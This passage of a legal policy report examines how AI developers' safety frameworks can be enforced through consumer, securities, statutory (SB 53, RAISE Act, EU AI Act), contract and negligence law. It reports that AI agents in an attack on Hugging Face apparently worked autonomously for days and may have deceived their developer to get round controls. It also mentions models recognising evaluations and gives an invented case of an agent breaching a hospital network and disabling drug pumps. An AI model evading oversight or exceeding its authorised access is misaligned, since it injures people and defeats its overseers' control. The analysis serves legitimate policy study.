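Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits brought a much broader case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law and claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They want the court to stop all five from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

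The groups base their central accusation on the companies' own warnings, and do not identify any public assurance as false. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's remark that the technology could destroy civilisation. They write that "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," and argue that a court should make the companies stop if they are telling the truth about the danger.

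The plaintiffs may have a practical reason for arguing the case this way. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In the *Tobacco II* cases (2009), the California Supreme Court added that private plaintiffs who allege misrepresentation must have relied on it. Groups that have long distrusted AI companies could hardly claim to have believed the companies' assurances. They say instead that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The same court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association in 2023, so the argument is serious, though the companies may well dispute it.

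Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Meta declined to comment when the groups sued and that the other companies did not immediately respond. The court has not decided whether the claims are sound. Its decision may show much about whether judges think they can halt an industry because of its own warnings, but is less likely to settle what a safety commitment is worth.

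Other states have brought cases closer to ordinary consumer protection. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is for users, including children. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. In these cases, the people who allegedly received false assurances used the product themselves, so it is easier to see why the assurances would matter to them.

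### Nike's letters and free speech

A developer accused of misleading the public might answer that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its statements as part of a political debate. Nike tried this defence in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s, critics accused the company of buying its shoes from Asian factories that mistreated their workers. Nike denied it in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, claiming that Nike's statements about pay and conditions were false.

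American courts strongly protect political speech, even when it is mistaken, but they do not protect commercial speech, typically advertising, when it is false or misleading. The California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that Nike's statements were commercial, even though they were also part of a public controversy. Its reasons were that Nike was engaged in business, that it addressed the statements to actual or potential customers, and that they were factual claims about its own operations, made to help sell its products. The court did not decide whether the statements were true, and Nike later settled.

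By this reasoning, a developer's account of how it tests its models could be commercial speech, even in a blog post about the future of humanity. OpenAI's alleged assurances about its sandboxes concern its own operations, and many readers of such statements are customers. A chief executive's essay urging governments to slow AI down is much more clearly political. A safety framework contains both kinds of material, so a court might have to classify it sentence by sentence.

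The dissenting judges in *Kasky* objected that Nike risked a lawsuit for each mistake it made, while its critics could make mistakes freely. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it without deciding the question, so courts outside California are free to disagree with *Kasky*. Nike responded by withholding its next corporate responsibility report from the public.

AI developers might respond in the same way. A prosecutor can check a company's detailed claims about its safeguards, but would struggle to accuse it of deception if it published only platitudes. Deception law therefore gives developers a reason to say less, unless another law requires them to disclose information. California now has such a law for large frontier developers, and it also bans certain false statements about their frameworks.

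### What companies tell investors

Investors have their own right to sue under American law. If a company's registration statement, the document it must file before selling shares to the public, contains a material falsehood, people who buy shares in that offering can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic made its registration statement available on 26 October 2026. The sums could be very large, since the market expected Anthropic to raise about $100 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

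Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic calls its aim of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity its "Company Purpose", but tells investors, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". It makes the same disclaimer about its efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and does not guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

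Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote Anthropic's admission in an earlier draft that models may know when the company is evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also conceded in the October filing that its models might advance too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

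After reading this, an investor could hardly claim to have believed that Anthropic's safeguards were certain to work. Courts often reject complaints about optimistic forecasts that came with specific warnings of what might go wrong. But a company can mislead investors by describing something as merely possible when it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed such a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed. Investors said Alphabet had warned in general terms about threats to users' data without disclosing a flaw it had already found in one of its services.

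Warnings to investors do not necessarily protect a company against a claim that it deceived its customers, either. People choosing a chatbot rarely read securities filings, so if a product page gave them a false impression of the developer's safeguards, a correction in a filing would not remove it. The filing might even help the FTC, as evidence of what the company knew when it wrote the page.

The duty not to mislead investors could also matter if a developer was more cautious than it had let them believe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety, and he takes the filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If Anthropic privately expected to hold back a lucrative model, prospective shareholders would want to know that too.

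### Is a safety framework just an ethics code?

If investors sue developers over their frameworks, the developers will probably rely on *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Mark Hurd, the chief executive of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken its code of conduct, partly by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, arguing that the company had misled investors by promoting the code while Hurd was violating it.

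The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal of the case. It regarded the code as aspirational because it set out how Hewlett-Packard wanted its people to behave, without implying that all of them always did. The judges also noted that listed companies are practically required to have an ethics code, and that if the pension fund were right, any of them could face a securities suit whenever somebody broke it.

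Some of what developers publish closely resembles Hewlett-Packard's code. Anthropic's founders, for example, called the company "deeply values-driven" in their letter to prospective shareholders. No reasonable investor would take that as a guarantee about the conduct of its roughly 5,300 employees.

The comparison is much weaker for a framework's specific procedures. Hurd hid his conduct from the company whose code he was breaking, but if a developer publishes a rule requiring it to test every major model for a certain danger before release, and its directors then decide to skip the test, the company itself has departed from its stated procedure. Even general statements about ethics can be grounds for a lawsuit if a company uses them to calm investors. In 2015 a federal judge in New York let investors sue Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, partly over such statements, which it had repeated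 while reports of corruption spread. A developer that pointed to its framework after every security incident could face a similar suit.

### Two sentences put to the test

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and higher levels indicate greater danger. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 as the original had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and cited an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, but it lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the company had also promised.

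The sentence is clearly a representation rather than vague praise, because it has a definite object and a deadline. Proving that it was likely to mislead would be much harder. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was insincere in 2023, and by the time it released the model it had replaced the policy and published the new one. A customer who looked up the policy in May 2025 would have found the current rules. One who remembered only the original promise might have been misled, since the main version history did not mention that Anthropic had dropped it, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

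An FTC case from 2004 shows why the revision would probably protect Anthropic. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses for children, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The FTC objected because customers had handed over their details in reliance on the earlier terms. Anthropic's customers gave it nothing comparable in return for a definition of ASL-4. Probably few of them would have chosen a different chatbot if they had known the definition was incomplete, so the sentence would probably fail the materiality test too. The FTC would have had a better case if Anthropic had left the promise in its current policy and told business customers that it was following that policy exactly.

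In its August 2025 framework, xAI says "we may notify" law enforcement in certain emergencies, so it could stay silent in such an emergency without contradicting the statement. The statement would be misleading only if xAI had already decided never to notify law enforcement, because readers would then wrongly believe that it might. To prove that, the FTC would probably need an internal document or a witness from inside the company.

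## When does a statute oblige a company to follow its own safety framework?

Since January 2026, a California statute has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Under deception law, by contrast, departing from a framework is unlawful only if the developer misleads someone.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

The statute requires each of these companies to write and publish a safety framework, lets the company decide most of its content, and penalises the company for departing from it. American seafood processors have worked under a similar arrangement since the 1990s. A plant that smokes salmon must work out where bacteria could grow, write a plan with limits on temperature and time, and keep records showing that it stayed within them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argued that this approach suits industries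 where companies differ widely and the government can't easily prescribe a method or measure the results.

A legislature that named a particular test for dangerous biological knowledge in frontier AI models would probably find it out of date within a year, and developers know more about their models than any state agency does. A statute can avoid both problems by letting companies write their own safety frameworks, but each company then decides how strict its own rule will be. Food inspectors can reject a salmon processor's safety plan if it would not keep the fish safe, but California gave nobody a comparable power to reject an AI safety framework that covers the required topics.

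A framework under such a statute is an unusual kind of law, because a court can enforce it but the company that must obey it can also rewrite it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, and Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. The act made an existing industry practice compulsory. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public (full text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

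The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers.

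A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to serious incidents, and the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

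The verb "approaches" requires little. A company that hardly ever uses outside assessors could satisfy the law by describing that approach accurately. But its framework must now address outside assessment, which the company could omit when frameworks were voluntary.

The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a serious crime if a person did it. If a company's framework also promises, for example, to protect children from harmful conversations, California probably cannot use SB 53 to enforce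 that promise.

A second set of duties concerns honesty. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework. The state does not have to show that the statement would have affected anyone's decision to buy a product, a requirement that is a serious obstacle to using ordinary consumer law. The ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

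Developers must also publish a report, which can be a system card, on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, which would be hard to defend under this rule. The law exempts access given to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate a model, but that would hardly cover a free app open to the general public.

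Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. They may change them at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law does not require the justification to be good, and it does not require advance notice. A company could apparently adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it the same day, and tell the public about the rule four weeks later.

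Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company required to have a framework, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a breach that lasted for months or affected several models might cost more than $1 million.

The attorney general would struggle to discover a breach from outside. SB 53 requires no independent audit, though large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from July's attack on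 Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore probably had to report the attack under SB 53 only if its agents had used deception against OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Employees may be a better source. The law protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken SB 53. Departing from its own framework is one way a company breaks it. The engineer whose manager told her to skip a required test could therefore report a breach of the law as well as of company policy, provided the test was meant to address a catastrophic risk and was still in the framework.

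SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so the terms of a military contract could in principle take precedence over a published safeguard.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, where the only higher level is Critical. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out. The model had succeeded in 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, versus about 53% for its predecessor.

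Within days, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the complaint was about safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do. The framework called for these safeguards when a model reached the High level in cybersecurity and the company used it on a large scale internally. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model.

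OpenAI had added other safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* page for software developers says that the High rating "requires additional safeguards", such as training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and diverting suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against customers who misuse the model, but they would do much less to protect against a model that was itself working against OpenAI.

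OpenAI replied that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only when a High cybersecurity rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in OpenAI's tests or in the judgement of its internal experts. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

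OpenAI's reading has some merit, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour has less opportunity to carry out a plan against its developer than one that can work for a week. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show the model lacked the necessary autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already ranked first in the world at completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

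OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but relied on indirect tests to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. In the model's system card, OpenAI had written that its performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement does not prove that the model had reached the relevant level, but the remark is awkward for OpenAI, which used the same document to explain why the safeguards did not apply.

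If the clause reads as Nolan describes it, the Midas Project has the better argument, because the condition about autonomy came from the system card, not the framework. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework and publishing its reasons, which is all SB 53 requires.

SB 53 does not settle who decides what an ambiguous framework means. A judge might read the ambiguity against the company that wrote the framework, as judges often do with standard-form contracts, or in the company's favour because a penalty is at stake. The law's exception for reasonable, honest mistakes covers statements about compliance, such as OpenAI's announcement that it was confident it had complied, but not the failure to comply. A judge could still take an honest misreading into account when setting the penalty.

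The argument resumed after the Hugging Face attack. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models involved had apparently operated independently for days. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so their behaviour doesn't prove anything about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it makes it difficult for OpenAI to use the same defence again. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were, now that the models' autonomy was obvious.

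Johnston and other critics also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. But Johnston admitted that the wording left room for dispute. One route to the Critical level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were serious enough. The company could also argue that it may resume work once it has specified the standards, before it has met them.

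### Has California enforced the law?

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. In November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the same two claims. The duty to comply with a framework therefore seems not to have been tested in court yet.

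SB 53 could still be relevant to the case. California's ban on unlawful business practices allows a plaintiff to rely on a breach of another statute, and SB 53 leaves the state's other legal powers intact. If any of the internal policies that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking were part of its published framework and concerned catastrophic risk, breaking them would also violate SB 53.

The older Unfair Competition Law has practical advantages for Bonta over SB 53. He does not have to prove that the risk was catastrophic, and he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. According to IBTimes UK, he is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. That is much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total could grow if the court counts many violations.

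Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may well dispute this, and its spokesman said in October that the company looked forward to working with Bonta's office. If Bonta is right, even a prosecutor with subpoenas may have trouble establishing whether a company followed its framework.

### New York and Illinois

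New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, under which each large developer writes its own framework. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for a repeated violation.

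Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie writes that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. These audits address the weakness of California's system, because an auditor who can read the internal test results can discover that a company skipped a test without waiting for a whistleblower. But, as under the White House accord, a lax company can still pass if it wrote the important rules itself.

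### Europe's voluntary code and compulsory duties

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties have applied since August 2025, and no company can opt out of them. Nolan wrote in July that the Act obliges frontier developers to adopt a policy like OpenAI's. That is close to right, but the obligation has two parts, and these duties are only the first.

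The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, explains how to carry out these duties in more detail than the Act does. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs the safety chapter undertakes to write a framework, follow it, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework must deal with four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own levels of acceptable risk and undertakes to proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable.

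Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and the Act requires it to take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting fines. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code may ask for more detail than the Act does, but the Act still required Meta to assess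 and reduce the same risks.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act for these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code. A signatory that ignored the code would lose its easiest defence, and the Commission could then fine it for failing to mitigate the risk.

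| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
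| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission's most important power, which the American laws don't provide, is to find that a developer did too little about a danger even though it followed its framework perfectly. A Californian court can decide only whether the developer did what its framework promised.

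### Do these laws reward weak frameworks?

SB 53 gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Two developers might each release a powerful model without checking whether it could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The first had promised in its framework to run that check, while the second had said only that it "may consider" one. The public is in equal danger from both, but under SB 53 only the first has failed to comply with its framework. A lawyer would advise either company to use the vaguer wording next time. This incentive is a serious objection to the law, because the frameworks were vague even before any law applied to them. Johnston similarly called SB 53's floor low because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

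Defenders of SB 53 can point first to the minimum requirements it sets for a framework's content. A framework that had no thresholds or left out internal use would not comply. Some duties also apply whatever the framework says. xAI's August 2025 framework says only that the company "may" notify law enforcement in certain emergencies, but SB 53 requires it to tell the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts lives in immediate danger. But SB 53 has few such duties, and none forbids a company to release a dangerous model.

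Publicity may also restrain companies. A developer that materially weakens its framework has to publish the change and a justification, which journalists, employees and competitors can read. That may deter a company with a reputation for caution, but it is less likely to deter one that already publishes little and does not mind poor marks from watchdog groups.

Independent auditors can discourage vague rules if they are allowed to report that a rule is too vague to check. Customers and insurers learn little from a certification that a company did what was "appropriate", and they might notice. If auditors can't report vagueness, audits will mostly catch companies that made definite promises and broke them, which is useful but slightly strengthens the incentive to promise less.

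The European system handles this better because a company cannot reduce its duties under the AI Act by writing a weaker framework. A developer that sells models in both markets needs a framework that satisfies the Commission, but it does not have to publish the same one in California, although that would be simplest. The code requires signatories to give the AI Office their full framework but allows them to publish only a summary. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to send the AI Office a detailed framework and publish a less detailed one in California for the attorney general to enforce. American states could prevent this by setting some minimum tests or by giving a regulator the power to reject an inadequate framework.

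### Could Washington displace the state laws?

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Its sponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require risk-management frameworks, model cards, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. It would therefore apply California's approach nationally and add an outside check like the one Illinois has chosen.

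The dispute is mostly about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze in a draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it. One of them, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

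As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

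Technology companies want a single national rule. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel that conflicting state requirements could be especially costly for small businesses. That concern is fair for AI law in general but applies less to SB 53, whose framework duties cover only companies with revenues above $500 million. New York also removed much of the conflict by copying California.

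President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides some state AI laws, such as Colorado's, where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

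Political pressure can stop or weaken AI laws faster than lawsuits can. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53, was "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department.

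The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. But they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto.

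## Can contract, negligence or company law enforce a commitment?

Unlike SB 53, contract, negligence and company law allow private people to sue, but each is open to different people. Many of the people most at risk from a dangerous model cannot use contract or company law.

### What did anyone give in return?

American courts generally enforce a promise, however serious, only if there was consideration, meaning something that the promisor asked for in exchange and that the other side gave or promised. If a woman promises her nephew a car as a present, he cannot sue when she changes her mind, but he could if she had promised it in return for his painting her house and he had painted it.

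A promise to the whole world can meet this requirement. In *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English court enforced a newspaper advertisement offering £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the company's smoke ball as directed. Louisa Carlill had done what the company asked of readers, using the ball three times a day for weeks, and caught influenza.

The Seoul commitments and the White House accord require nothing from the public. A lawyer might argue that the government gave something in return for the accord by letting the companies police themselves, but such a political understanding is probably too vague to be a bargain. A better argument is that the signatories exchanged promises with each other, since one promise can be consideration for another. On that view, Google could sue Mistral for failing to publish a framework. The claim would probably fail because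 the companies called their commitments voluntary, and courts do not enforce an agreement that the parties did not mean to be legally binding. Competitors who made a binding agreement to withhold products might also face antitrust questions.

Paying customers have given the developer something of value, but in exchange for access to a model under the developer's terms of service. These terms commonly include clauses that make them the entire agreement and allow the developer to change the service. A customer would therefore struggle to show that a separately published safety framework was part of the contract.

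### Promises that people rely on

A person who gave nothing in return for a promise can sometimes enforce it through promissory estoppel, which protects people who act on a promise. H2O's *Restatement (2d) 90 Promise Reasonably Inducing Action or Forbearance* reproduces the conditions in section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. The promisor must have had reason to expect that the promise would make someone act or hold back, someone must have done so because of it, and enforcing the promise must be the only way to avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy "as justice requires".

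In *Ricketts v. Scothorn* (1898), a grandfather gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she would not have to work. She gave up her job as a bookkeeper, and after he died the court made his estate pay. According to H2O's *Promissory estoppel*, a chapter of an online casebook, some lawyers initially thought section 90 would apply only to family and charitable gifts, but courts have applied it more widely.

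The most likely claimant against an AI developer is a business customer. Suppose a developer assures a hospital that it will test every update for a certain fault, and the hospital relies on this and cancels its own testing contract. If the developer then skips the test, the hospital can show a definite promise, foreseeable reliance and a measurable cost. It might recover what it spent on replacement tests, though a judge would be less likely to order the developer to carry out the testing it promised.

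A rival could bring a similar claim if it had delayed its own model because the other Seoul signatories promised restraint. It would have to prove that it delayed for that reason, and the others would reply that each company set its own thresholds. They could also point out that their frameworks allow revision, so it is unreasonable to rely on any particular version for long. Members of the public would struggle to show that they relied on a safety framework at all, because hardly any of them have acted differently because of one.

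### Putting the same words into a contract

The hospital could avoid most of these problems by writing the testing promise into its purchase contract and forbidding changes without its consent. It would then be paying for the promise, and could cancel the contract or claim damages if the developer broke it. A government department that buys AI models can do the same, usually with more bargaining power.

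In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed in October, Rob Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring of its business, and OpenAI agreed to a list of conditions, several of them about safety. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, whereas OpenAI can amend its Preparedness Framework whenever it likes.

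Someone outside a contract can sue on it only if the parties intended to give people like her that right, and courts are reluctant to find that intention in contracts with a government. If a developer breaks a contractual promise to a hospital, the hospital's neighbours normally have no claim under that contract.

### The tugs without radios

A person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue for negligence even if the defendant promised her nothing. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, fell below the standard of care and so caused her injury. The standard of care is the level of caution the law requires of a reasonable person or company, and safety commitments can help a court decide how high that level is.

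In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for the loss of two coal barges in a gale in March 1928. The owner's tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed the storm warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. Tug owners did not yet generally supply receivers. Hand wrote that what is usual is normally also prudent, but that an industry "never may set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages".

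Hand used "tests" to mean legal standards, though AI developers also set their own tests in the ordinary sense. Under his rule, a developer that did what its competitors did could still be negligent if all of them had neglected an obvious and affordable precaution. Following custom is evidence in a developer's favour and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. A developer may depart from custom because it has found a better method.

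Courts treat a company's own rules with similar caution. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that the store's safety manual was evidence of what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company may ask more of its staff than ordinary care demands and that the legal standard does not depend on what the company believes. Juries can often still see such rules, which may show that the company knew of a danger and had a practical way to reduce it.

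Outside guidelines can be used in the same way. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), by BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for industry, notes that courts and regulators often refer to voluntary standards when judging whether conduct was reasonable. It gives the example of the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

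### An invented case: the agent and the drug pumps

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to check whether each new agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, stays within the systems its user has authorised. The check takes five days, and four of the developer's five main rivals run something similar. The developer skips it for one agent to beat a competitor's launch. A month later, a delivery company tells the agent to look for faults in the company's software. The agent instead gets into a hospital's network and shuts down the pumps that give patients their drugs, and one patient suffers brain damage.

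The patient has no contract with the developer and has never heard of its framework, so she sues for negligence. The developer would struggle to deny that it owed her a duty, even though she is a stranger to it. People generally have a duty not to create foreseeable risks of physical injury, and the developer's own framework shows it foresaw that an agent might exceed its authorised limits.

The parties would next dispute whether a reasonable company would have run the check. The patient would rely on the framework and the four rivals. The developer would say its framework was stricter than the law and the check was of little use. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), fifteen years after the tugs case, Hand suggested a way to think about such arguments: leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the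 loss (L), or B < P × L.

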